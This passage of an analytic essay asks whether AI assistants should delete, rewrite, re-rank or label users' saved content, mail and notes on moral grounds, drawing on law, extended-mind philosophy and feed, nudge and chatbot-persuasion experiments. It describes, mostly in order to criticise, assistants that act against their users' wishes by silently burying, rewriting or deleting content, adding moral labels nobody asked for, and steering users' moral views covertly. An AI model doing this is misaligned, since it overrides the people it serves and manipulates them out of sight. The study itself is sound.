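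These cases bind governments, not companies. In *Lamont* the Court stressed that Congress was acting, and the First Amendment expressly restrains Congress. A company that hides a customer's bookmarks does not violate *Stanley*, and the reasons behind that ruling apply to it only partly. A company cannot imprison anyone, and an annoyed customer can switch to a competitor. But an assistant already has access to the customer's files, while Georgia needed a warrant and a team of officers to look through one man's desk.

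### Control and ownership

In July 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers. Amazon said a third party had added the books to its store without holding the rights (Italie, 2009, *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle*). It refunded customers but gave them no warning. According to the Los Angeles Times (2009), some people went to bed in the middle of *1984* and found it missing when they woke.

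Justin Gawronski, a high school student in Michigan, had been taking notes in his copy for a summer assignment. He sued, saying the notes were useless without the passages they referred to. Parekh's *Amazon Settles Kindle Digital Book Deletion for $150K* lists the legal claims, which included breach of contract, conversion (treating someone else's property as one's own) and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's possessions). AFP's *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (2009) reports that fewer than 2,000 Kindles were affected. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the deletion "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles".

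In the settlement, Amazon promised not to remotely delete or modify works on Kindles in the United States, with four exceptions, which TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009) reproduces. Amazon may act if the user consents, if the user asks for a refund or fails to pay, if a court or regulator orders it, or if the change is reasonably necessary to protect the consumer, the device or its network. No exception mentions moral objections. The agreement's example of protecting the consumer is removing malicious code, and stretching that exception to cover bad influences would leave little of the promise. Amazon's original reason for the deletion, that the seller lacked the rights, would not be enough either without an order or the customer's consent. Because the promise covers modification, it also matters for e-books that publishers revise after sale.

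Ownership may not explain what was wrong with the deletion. InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000* reports that Amazon licensed the books to its customers rather than selling them outright, though lawyers doubted that the licence allowed deletion. The digital rights group EFF argued that Amazon had apparently broken its own terms. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the question. If customers had lost only property, the refund should have compensated them. But it did not make up for the loss of Gawronski's notes, which were his own work whatever the licence said about the book. Amazon later offered to restore the deleted copies, and the settlement provided for the notes to be restored with them.

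A person who saves links chooses the pages, names them and puts them in some order. They can reasonably expect to control the resulting list, even though they do not own the pages and often do not own the server that stores it. Similarly, a dry cleaner asked to press a coat has no permission to cut off its fur collar, even if the customer only borrowed the coat.

People sign away control of their content, which weakens an argument based on that control. A developer could use its terms of service to reserve a right to remove immoral material, and few users would read far enough to see it. The argument therefore depends on what counts as real consent.

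### Notes as memory

Some philosophers think a person's notes can be part of their mind, in which case altering them is more like altering the person than damaging a possession. The best-known argument is in *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which compares two people. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, gets there by looking up the address in the notebook he always carries.

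Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the same is true of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would believe the museum was there and walk to that street.

Four features make the notebook's entries count as Otto's beliefs. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he trusts it automatically, and he consciously accepted each entry in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, and they leave open whether Otto would believe an entry someone else had inserted. They think certain computer files might qualify, but the internet as a whole probably would not. They also suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes matter morally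 as much as interfering with their person.

By this standard, someone's record of when to take their medicines could be part of their memory, but most of the 2,000 saved links could not. People forget much of what they bookmark, and a user who saved gambling pages for a talk against gambling does not accept what the pages say.

In *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016), Carter and Palermos apply the argument to law. They define personal assault as intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for their mental or other faculties. If a device can be such a part, then deliberately compromising it is plausibly an assault. In their example, a hacker disables two people's laptops. One laptop is new, while the other's owner has spent two years arranging folders, shortcuts and settings to fit the way they think. On this view, only the second owner has suffered an assault. Carter and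 Palermos claim only that the idea of extended assault deserves serious consideration, and do not insist that extended cognition is true.

Their test for whether a device is part of a person's mind is whether the two continuously affect each other. They say phone numbers stored on a SIM card and a shopping list both fail, because the person only puts information in and later takes it out. A plain list of saved links looks similar. Research notes that someone rereads and reworks every day would have a better chance of passing.

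Good intentions may not be much of a defence against the charge of assault, though the charge also fits moral interventions less well because the developer usually means to help. Carter and Palermos also describe assault as force used on a person without consent, and a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient cannot excuse the operation by pointing to its benefit.

One objection is that an owner can replace a broken device and restore its contents from a backup. One answer is that the online account holding the backup then needs the protection. That answer is a good one for assistants, because they can sometimes reach both the device and the account. William Baude recovered his lecture notes only because Claude could not reach the earlier versions stored in Dropbox.

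Many philosophers reject the extended mind. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing can affect someone's thinking, even constantly, without being part of it. Robert Rupert holds that minds rely heavily on outside tools but stay inside the body. Gertler treats the claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain as more contentious than the claim that thinking can use outside equipment. Popple (2026), in *The Write Kind of Memory*, argues that living memory reconstructs what it recalls and helps to regulate what a person believes, whereas Otto's notebook does neither. Clark and Chalmers regard the differences between Otto and Inga as shallow, but this one seems deeper because it concerns what memory does, not merely where it is.

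Even if the critics are right that the notebook is only a tool, changing "53rd" to "51st" still sends Otto to the wrong street, and because he trusts the notebook, he has no reason to check. The harm depends on his reliance and trust, not on whether the notebook is part of his mind. Carter and Palermos mention people with dementia or brain damage who use their phones in place of memory, and for them a silent change could be dangerous.

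Popple's objection strengthens the case for leaving notes alone. People write things down partly because their memories change over time. If an assistant quietly softens an unkind remark in a diary, the entry no longer preserves what the owner wrote, and the owner may come to remember the softened version.

### Shared folders, employers' files and letters

Suppose a couple share the folder of links, and one of them, a recovering gambler, asks the assistant to remove the betting sites. People are entitled to limit their own reading, but deleting the links would also limit the partner's. The law in *Rowan* let a householder extend an order to children under 19 living at home, but gave no such power over another adult. An assistant can often avoid the conflict by hiding the links in one person's view and leaving the shared copy intact. The memory argument complicates this, because Clark and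 Chalmers allow that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner may serve as the other's notebook. Removing something from one partner's own files might then be a loss to both.

For files held by an employer, the three arguments lead to different conclusions. *Stanley* relied heavily on the privacy of the home, so it does little to protect someone reading at work. The ownership argument favours the employer, who can usually decide what its systems hold. But a saleswoman's notes on her clients may be her working memory, whoever owns the laptop, so an employer who wants them changed has reason to tell her first. None of these arguments gives the assistant's developer any authority. If an assistant deletes a crude email from the company's archive because it is offensive, it overrides the employer as well as the employee and may destroy the evidence for a harassment complaint.

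The recipient of a letter normally owns the paper or holds the message, while the writer keeps the copyright in the words. Legal protection for private letters has had limits. In an 1890 case cited in *Stanley*, the Supreme Court held that a ban on mailing obscene matter did not cover a private sealed letter, partly out of regard for the security of private correspondence. Congress later extended the ban to letters, and the Court upheld it.

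A person who receives a cruel letter from a parent may throw it away, or may ask an assistant to keep such letters out of sight, much as a householder could under *Rowan*. If the assistant deletes the letter without being asked, the recipient loses the chance to answer it, or to show it to a court if it contains a threat. The parent may also think the recipient chose not to answer. If the assistant rewrites the letter in kinder words, the recipient may forgive the parent because of words the parent never wrote.

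## Ranking and selecting what a person sees

If an assistant moves a cruel letter to the bottom of an inbox, or gambling pages to the end of a folder, the user may never scroll far enough to see them. Ranking can therefore keep content from a user, even though it deletes nothing and so looks like the mildest moral intervention available.

### How a language model reorders a list

Software can rank a feed, an inbox or a reading list by a moral value in much the same way. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that does this for posts on X, formerly Twitter. They took their values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory lists 19, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. The system works as follows:

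1. A browser extension collects some 200 posts from the user's own feed.
2. The software sends each post to a language model, GPT-4o, with definitions of the 19 values and two examples that the researchers scored by hand.
3. The model returns a score from 0 to 6 for each value, where 6 means that the post strongly expresses it.
4. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. A positive weight asks for more of the value and a negative weight for less.
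5. The software multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals. Tied posts keep their original order.
6. The user sees the top 20.

The last step turns ranking into selection, because about nine posts in ten never appear.

The model's scores are roughly as good as one person's. On 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated, the model's scores differed from the human average by 0.95 points, while a single rater differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. An error of nearly one point on a scale of 0 to 6 could easily change the order of similar posts. Posts that contradict a value and posts unrelated to it also both score 0, so a system that ranked for caring would treat a cruel post and a weather forecast the same way.

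Jahanbakhsh and colleagues left X's own ranking out of their calculation, since X had already selected the posts, but they note that it could enter as one more weighted term. With a single moral value, the calculation then becomes:

score = relevance + weight × value

Relevance is an estimate of how much the item will interest the person, based, for example, on what they have opened before. Value measures how far the item supports or conflicts with the moral value, and the weight sets how much relevance one point of value is worth.

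Suppose a football fan asks an assistant to pick something to read from their saved links, and the developer has decided that the assistant should discourage gambling. The assistant scores each link for relevance from 0 to 10 and for value from −3 (promotes gambling) to 3 (helps people avoid it). The numbers in the table are invented. The last three columns each show a link's score, with its rank in brackets.

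| Item | Relevance | Value | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday's betting odds | 9 | −3 | 9 (1st) | 7.5 (2nd) | 3 (5th) |
| Match report | 8 | 0 | 8 (2nd) | 8 (1st) | 8 (2nd) |
| How bookmakers set odds | 7 | −1 | 7 (3rd) | 6.5 (3rd) | 5 (4th) |
| Lentil soup recipe | 6 | 0 | 6 (4th) | 6 (4th) | 6 (3rd) |
| How to block your betting account | 4 | 3 | 4 (5th) | 5.5 (5th) | 10 (1st) |

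The betting page loses first place once the weight exceeds one third, because 9 − 3 × weight is then less than 8. Above a weight of 1 it comes last, and above four thirds the page the user is least likely to want comes first. If the screen shows only three items, a weight of 2 also hides the article on how bookmakers set odds, which might do more to put someone off betting than any warning.

The user cannot tell from the finished list how much moral judgment affected the ranking. A betting page may rank last because of a moral judgment or because the user has not opened it for a year.

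Ranking messages by civility is riskier in an inbox than in a feed. When a feed drops one post, another takes its place, and the reader seldom loses much. Messages in an inbox were sent to the user specifically, and some have deadlines. An assistant that ranked mail this way could bury a landlord's angry message about overdue rent.

### Field experiments on feeds

Most of what researchers know about the effects of re-ranking comes from social media. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Affective polarization is hostility towards supporters of the other party. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024),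 gives the procedure and figures.

A browser extension intercepted each batch of posts before it reached the screen. One model picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5 checked these for eight features, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and distrust of people in general. A post with at least four of the features counted as hostile. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts down for some participants and added them higher up for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

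To demote a post, the software multiplied its position by its number of hostile features and by ten, then moved it down that many places. A post in third place with five features would fall 150 places, more than the 94 posts the median participant looked at in a day. The treatment cut participants' exposure to hostile posts by 91%. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service, "We didn't remove anything", and said that removal might raise concerns about censorship. Anyone who scrolled far enough would still find the posts, but few participants can have noticed any difference from removal.

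The effect on attitudes was much smaller. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to at least three years of change in American attitudes. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while reading, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

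Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and much longer experiment. For six months from September 2024 they altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users, randomly assigning 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five ranking algorithms:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved compassionate, curious and well-reasoned posts up.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and moved insults and moral outrage down.
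- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that broke political stereotypes.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible news outlets.

Across the five algorithms, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by an average of 1.5 degrees out of 100. On the team's combined index of polarization, the effect was 0.027 standard deviations, which is tiny. It was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the team tested ten main outcomes, so the result needs some caution. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which not everyone would call an improvement. The team found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence.

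Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that these algorithms may have displaced posts that people found meaningful. Time on the platforms hardly changed, falling by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and rising by 0.32 on X.

Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because less polarized users would share less polarizing posts and people who post for a living would adapt to the new algorithm. Neither would happen if an assistant ranked the contents of one person's private folder. Bookmakers, for example, would not change their websites because an assistant buried one user's gambling pages. The small effects in the experiment are therefore probably a better guide to private ranking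 than the larger effects expected across a whole platform.

The team also had trouble measuring its values. It dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly detected long comments, and dropped others for profanity and flirtation because they flagged too many constructive posts. The researchers were looking for such faults, but a user whose assistant ranked articles for "integrity" would be unlikely to discover that it was actually ranking them by length.

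The third experiment tested a feed that X itself had designed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

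Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after it was off. Ranking may therefore have effects that restoring the old order does not undo. An assistant can put a user's links back in their original order, but by then the user may have spent a month reading other things.

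### What the participants knew

Everyone in these three experiments agreed to take part, but not everyone knew what would happen to their feed. Gauthier and colleagues told participants which feed to use and paid them to stay on it. In the other two experiments, people consented to an extension that might alter their feeds but did not learn which treatment they received. Piccardi and colleagues told participants only the essentials about the study's purpose so that expectations would not influence their answers. Afterwards, 74.2% of participants reported no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed changes the researchers had not made.

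In January 2012, Facebook researchers reduced the number of positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 people for a week to see whether emotions spread. The company relied on its general data policy and did not ask these users individually for consent. The published study drew heavy criticism for this, although the effects it measured were tiny.

Piccardi and colleagues defend their experiment partly on the ground that platforms already intervene in people's feeds. That may show that the experiment added little risk, but not that the platforms' practice is acceptable. The volunteers also consented only to a limited study that they could leave at any time. A developer therefore cannot cite this defense as permission to re-rank the mail of people who never volunteered.

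### Ranking by values the user chooses

People can also choose the values themselves, either by writing filters in their own words or by using numerical controls that researchers have built. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank a feed by 78 qualities, including wisdom and usefulness. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the results of such controls.

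In one experiment, 141 X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. Software then ranked posts from each person's own feed by one value that the person had rated highly, and showed the result next to X's normal ranking without saying which was which. Participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set how much weight each value had in the ranking. They identified the value-ranked feed in 72.6% of trials if they had moved one slider and in 61.5% if they had moved more. Each experiment took a single session, so neither tested whether people would want such a feed for months.

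The controls work, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude from the results. But when people had moved several sliders, they chose the wrong feed in more than a third of trials, even though they had set the weights minutes earlier and could see both feeds side by side. In ordinary use, people have no second feed to compare, and they would be even less likely to notice a weight that somebody else had set.

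People's slider settings also matched their personal values only loosely. Among the 47 participants who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between a person's questionnaire answers and their slider settings was 0.39. Someone may value achievement and still be tired of reading about other people's promotions. So an assistant could correctly infer a user's moral values from years of mail and still be wrong about what the user wants to read.

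### What nudges achieve

Lowering an item in a list is a nudge if the user can still reach it easily, so research on nudging gives another estimate of how much moral ranking could change behavior. Mertens and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis in 2022. According to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, it drew on more than 200 studies and 440 measured effects. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, this would put the average nudged person ahead of about two thirds of the people who weren't nudged.

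Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that find nothing, which inflates such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many results are missing and corrects for them. Their estimates, in standard deviations, were as follows.

| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, using only each study's most precise result |
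|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

"Structure" nudges are the closest to ranking because they change defaults and the effort an option requires. Their corrected effect estimates are also the least certain, with plausible values from zero to more than 0.4. Maier and colleagues call the evidence on structural nudges undecided, so their overall conclusion that no evidence remains that nudges work is too strong for this kind. They also found signs that effects vary widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average is near zero. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also disagreed with the optimistic reading of the meta-analysis.

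*RCTs to Scale* (2022), by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, draws on the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that run trials for government agencies, including unpublished trials. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference, and that differences between the nudges themselves explain most of the rest. The 1.4-point figure is probably more realistic because their sample did not depend on publication, though many of these nudges were letters and emails rather than changes to the order of a list.

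Nudges can still work when people know about them. George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), using a hypothetical form about end-of-life medical care with one option already selected. They told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default influenced both groups. A recent review, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, concludes more generally that disclosure does not affect people's susceptibility to nudges, but whether they already wanted the option does.

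This undermines one possible excuse for silent ranking, that it would fail if users knew about it. However, the research does not cover moral judgments, and a person who learns that an assistant has put the betting pages last *because gambling is wrong* might go straight to them in irritation. Going by the review's second finding, moving betting pages down should mainly help people who want to bet less, since people who are happy with their gambling will probably just scroll down to the pages. Those who want to bet less are also the most likely to agree if the assistant asks.

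Ranking has a large effect on what people see and, so far as anyone has measured, a small effect on their attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure by 91% and changed feelings by two degrees. That change might be worthwhile across a whole society. But when an assistant ranks the content in one person's folder, that person will almost certainly lose access to some of it for a slight moral benefit, which isn't worthwhile unless they asked for the ranking.

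### Some order is unavoidable

Thaler and Sunstein call their defence of nudges *libertarian paternalism*, because nudges aim to make people better off but leave them free to choose. Their book *Nudge* (2008) opens with the manager of school cafeterias, who finds that where she puts the food affects what the children eat. She could arrange it for the children's benefit, at random, for profit, or to match what they would have picked anyway. Thaler and Sunstein argue that since she has to put the food somewhere, she may as well help the children.

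Some of an assistant's tasks resemble arranging the cafeteria, because an assistant that answers a search or summarises the day's news must put something first. But a folder of saved links already has an order, usually the one in which the user saved them, and the assistant can leave it alone. Sunstein doubts that there is a coherent distinction between acting and failing to act. On that view, leaving the betting pages at the top is as much a choice as moving them. Koralus answers that any government that isn't totalitarian needs the distinction, because there is much that it must refrain from preventing. An assistant working in someone's private folder seems to need it too, because most of what it could change there is for the user to decide.

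When an assistant has to choose an order, it needs some basis for choosing, but that doesn't entitle it to rank a user's content on moral grounds. Sorting by date, title or relevance would work as well. Alphabetical order would put a site called Aces Casino near the top, but the user can predict that.

Defenders of moral ranking have a better argument against relevance, which is that a ranking without an explicit moral weight can still favour some values over others. If an assistant estimates relevance from clicks, a compulsive gambler's clicks will keep betting pages at the top, and an assistant that declines to weigh values will in practice serve the compulsion. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found something similar on X, where the normal feed was strongest in posts expressing pleasure and novelty and weaker in posts expressing socially focused values.

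This is a good reason to distrust clicks as a measure of what people want, and to ask the gambler instead or give less weight to what they open at three in the morning. If the gambler says they are trying to quit, the assistant can count that goal as part of relevance and rank betting pages lower for a reason the gambler gave. The assistant can do all of this without holding that gambling is wrong.

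When two items are equally relevant, an assistant has to put one of them first, but that does not justify choosing on moral grounds. Moral ranking is easiest to defend in these ties because it does not make the results less relevant. However, sorting by date or at random would break the tie just as well, without putting hunting pages second in millions of lists. The developer must still have a reason for whatever order it chooses.

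### The publicity test

Thaler and Sunstein would limit nudges by a *publicity principle* borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, under which a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. They recommend the principle to private organisations too. It would rule out a company secretly lowering its critics' pages in users' search results, since the company could hardly announce this.

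The test is less effective against sincere moralists. A developer that believed gambling to be ruinous might openly announce that its assistant puts betting sites last. It would pass, because the test depends on whether the developer would defend the policy, not on whether users would accept the defence. The result also depends on how specifically the policy is described. Most companies would happily defend a policy of "promoting well-being", but far fewer would want to publish a table showing that a hunting forum loses two points and a page about veganism gains one. The test is therefore of little use for value-based ranking unless developers apply it to the actual values and weights.

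Many users would not know about the weights even if the developer published them, since few people read such documents. The research on disclosure suggests that a developer could tell users about the weights next to the list without making the nudge much weaker, so a developer that refused would need some other reason for secrecy.

### Hypernudges and hidden influence

A school cafeteria that nudges children by how it arranges food shows every child the same counter. In a 2017 article, the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word *hypernudge* for influence that software tailors to one person and keeps updating as it collects data on how that person responds. For example, an assistant with access to a user's bank statements could move the betting pages down on payday, check whether the user looked for them, and if so, try something else the following month. Yeung regards such systems as far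 more powerful than ordinary nudges and doubts that notice and consent are enough to make them legitimate, partly because people cannot realistically assess what they are agreeing to.

The experiments so far give little support to the claim about power, since changing three platforms for six months moved an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. But they are not a fair test, because none of the five algorithms learned from experience which posts would change a particular person's mind. Yeung's worry about publicity is easier to confirm. If the order differs for each user and changes every week, a developer has no single arrangement to announce and defend.

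Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that such influence is manipulative when it is hidden and works by exploiting weaknesses in how a person decides. They count an influence as hidden when people are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Manipulation differs from persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine, and from coercion, whose victims know that someone is forcing them. The three authors object to manipulation even when it benefits its target, because it leads people to act for reasons that are not really their own.

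Silent moral ranking fits this definition well. Three quarters of the participants in the X experiment noticed nothing, and people struggled to recognise even rankings they had designed themselves. The method also relies on people's tendency to read what is at the top and seldom ask why it is there. Ordinary relevance ranking relies on the same habit and may be just as obscure to most users, but a user who asks for the most relevant links wants the assistant to put them first, so the habit helps them get what they asked for. A hidden moral weight uses the habit for a purpose the user does not know about.

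The assistant could make the ranking much less hidden by adding a line above the list, such as "Betting pages last. Sort by date instead?" The user could then undo the ranking with one click. But the user would also learn that somebody had passed judgment on the pages, and some users would mind that more than the order.

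## Labels, warnings and unrequested moral comment

Labels are visible to the user, unlike a hidden ranking, and they leave the item available. Whether labelling is a safe compromise depends largely on the wording, because "harmful" passes moral judgment on an item, whereas "accepts bets" only describes it.

### Descriptive and evaluative labels

A *descriptive* label identifies a feature that people could agree on even if they disagree about the item's merits, such as "contains violence". An *evaluative* label gives a verdict on the item or its source, such as "harmful source". *Moral comment* is a remark that an assistant adds to an answer. Users can ignore a tag in a folder, but they usually have to read a comment to reach the answer they asked for.

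| Saved page | Descriptive label | Evaluative label | Moral comment in an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting site | Accepts bets | Harmful | "Is this really good for you?" |
| Pirated books | Offers books without the publishers' permission | Thieves' site | "Authors lose income to sites like this." |
| Hunting forum | Photos of dead animals | Cruel | "Many people think killing for sport is wrong." |

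The last two comments are statements of fact, and both may be true. They still express disapproval, because the user didn't ask and the assistant had no other reason to bring the matter up.

Some words, such as "cruel", both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call the ideas behind them *thick concepts*. "Extremist" is similar, since it partly describes what a site advocates, but few people would apply it to a movement they support. A label such as "run by a group on the government's terrorism list" would be more useful because the user could check it.

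When someone asked Claude about WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, Claude called it "conspiracy-adjacent". Baker, in *When Claude is Wrong*, calls the label unsupported and derogatory. Baker is connected with the site and so has a stake, but the complaint has some merit whatever the site's quality, because "adjacent" identifies no article or false claim for readers to check or the site to answer.

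### The library standard

Librarians faced this problem around 1950, when a chapter of the Sons of the American Revolution, a patriotic society, pressed New Jersey libraries to label publications that favoured communism. The American Library Association responded in 1951 with a statement against labelling. Its current version, *Labeling Systems: An Interpretation of the Library Bill of Rights*, allows viewpoint-neutral directional aids, which save readers time and which they may ignore. It opposes prejudicial labels, which the association calls "a censor's tool". These labels warn readers off or restrict their access because of a value judgment about a work's content or its creator's background or views.

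By this standard, the label "accepts bets" is a directional aid because it helps a recovering gambler avoid the page and helps someone preparing a talk against gambling find it. The label "harmful" is prejudicial because it only discourages people from visiting the page.

"Photos of dead animals" is a harder case. The label is accurate, and some users would be glad of it. But if the assistant puts it on the hunting forum and not on a butcher's guide with similar pictures, the choice of where to apply it isn't neutral, even though the wording is. The association's interpretation accounts for this, because it holds that a directional aid has the same effect as a prejudicial label when a library uses it to suggest moral endorsement. An assistant therefore needs to apply a descriptive label to everything with that feature, or at least explain why it doesn't.

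The library standard only partly fits a private folder. A library's labels are seen by readers with many different views, whereas a folder may have only one reader, who can ask the assistant to tag every betting site "harmful". That tag doesn't prejudice the reader, because they chose it themselves. But a tag can spread further than a library sticker. If a researcher's links sync to a shared account, colleagues may see "hateful" beside the researcher's name without knowing who put it there.

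In its interpretation, the association states a professional principle and assumes that labels influence readers. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from research on false news.

### What warnings do to belief

Cameron Martel and David Rand pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024). Participants judged true and false news posts, either with no warnings or with warnings on most of the false posts. On average, the warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

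A label can influence people who have little respect for whoever wrote it. This helps fact-checkers, but it also means that an assistant's moral tags can influence a user who thinks its moral views are silly and assumes the tags will have no effect.

Labels can also change how people see unlabeled items. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed people headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. When no headlines carried warnings, people would have considered sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines carried a warning, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without one. Readers apparently took a missing warning as a sign that a headline had passed a check.

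Pennycook and colleagues also gave a mathematical model in which this inference is reasonable. In a simple version, let *p* be the share of items that are sound and *t* the share of unsound items that get a label, and suppose that sound items never get one. Then the chance that an unlabelled item is sound is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − t))

Suppose a user has saved 20 investment sites, half of them fraudulent, and the assistant labels six of the ten frauds. Ten of the remaining 14 sites are honest, so the chance that an unlabelled site is honest rises from 50% to 71%. A user who overestimates how many frauds the assistant catches will trust the unlabelled sites too much. If they believed it caught nine in ten, they would put the chance at 91%.

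When the researchers also marked some true headlines as true, readers could no longer assume that an unmarked headline had been verified, and their willingness to share unmarked false headlines fell to 26.9%.

### From factual labels to moral ones

The reasoning behind the implied truth effect also applies to moral labels. If an assistant tags the betting sites "harmful" and leaves a payday lender untagged, the user may conclude that the lender is acceptable. The remedy is hard to copy because the assistant would have to mark pages as morally acceptable, and a user who objects to having their gambling pages judged is unlikely to be reassured by approval of their other pages.

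The benefits of labeling false news carry over to moral labels less well than its influence on readers does. In the experiments on false news, the researchers knew which headlines were false, so a fall in belief was an improvement. If a label lowers someone's opinion of hunting, that is an improvement only if hunting is wrong, which no experiment can establish. A one-word label also gives the user no reasons. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in a 2009 article that people who accept a moral view purely on someone else's word lack moral understanding, even when the view is correct.

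Studies of content warnings come closer to the moral case, and they give developers little reason to add moral labels. Brad Bushman reported in 2006 that warning labels made people of all the ages tested more interested in violent television programmes, while labels that only described the content did not. In a 2023 meta-analysis of trigger warnings, Victoria Bridgland and colleagues found that the warnings made people more anxious beforehand, did not soften their reaction to the material, and did not generally lead them to avoid it. Neither result shows what would happen in a private folder, where the user chose the page and already knows what is on it. But labelling a betting site "harmful" could easily annoy the user without deterring them, or even make the site more appealing.

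### An experiment on moral persuasion

An assistant that talks with its user can argue, which a label of a word or two can't do. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference a short conversation can make. They recruited 53 people, with an average age of about 23, through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated the immorality of scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 to 9, and then discussed eight of them with chatbots.

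For four scenarios, the researchers instructed the chatbot to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the participant had given a rating above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about non-moral matters. Participants rated the scenarios again straight afterwards, and 47 participants did so once more about two weeks later.

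| Conversation | Average rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both changes were statistically significant and lasted. According to the abstract, the effects also grew stronger over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not significant. In the earlier experiment with models programmed to reason from rules or from consequences, part of the change had faded by the third measurement.

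The result is harder to interpret because the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way by chance when people answer a second time. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check on this drift because they mixed high and low first ratings, which would drift in opposite directions and largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out chance drift as the explanation. Having the chatbot push some people away from the middle would have tested this more directly.

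The evidence that participants were unaware of the persuasion is also limited. The researchers infer it from participants finding the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, but people can like someone they know is trying to change their minds. The effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers was inconsistent, so it is uncertain how much the new ratings would affect what people do.

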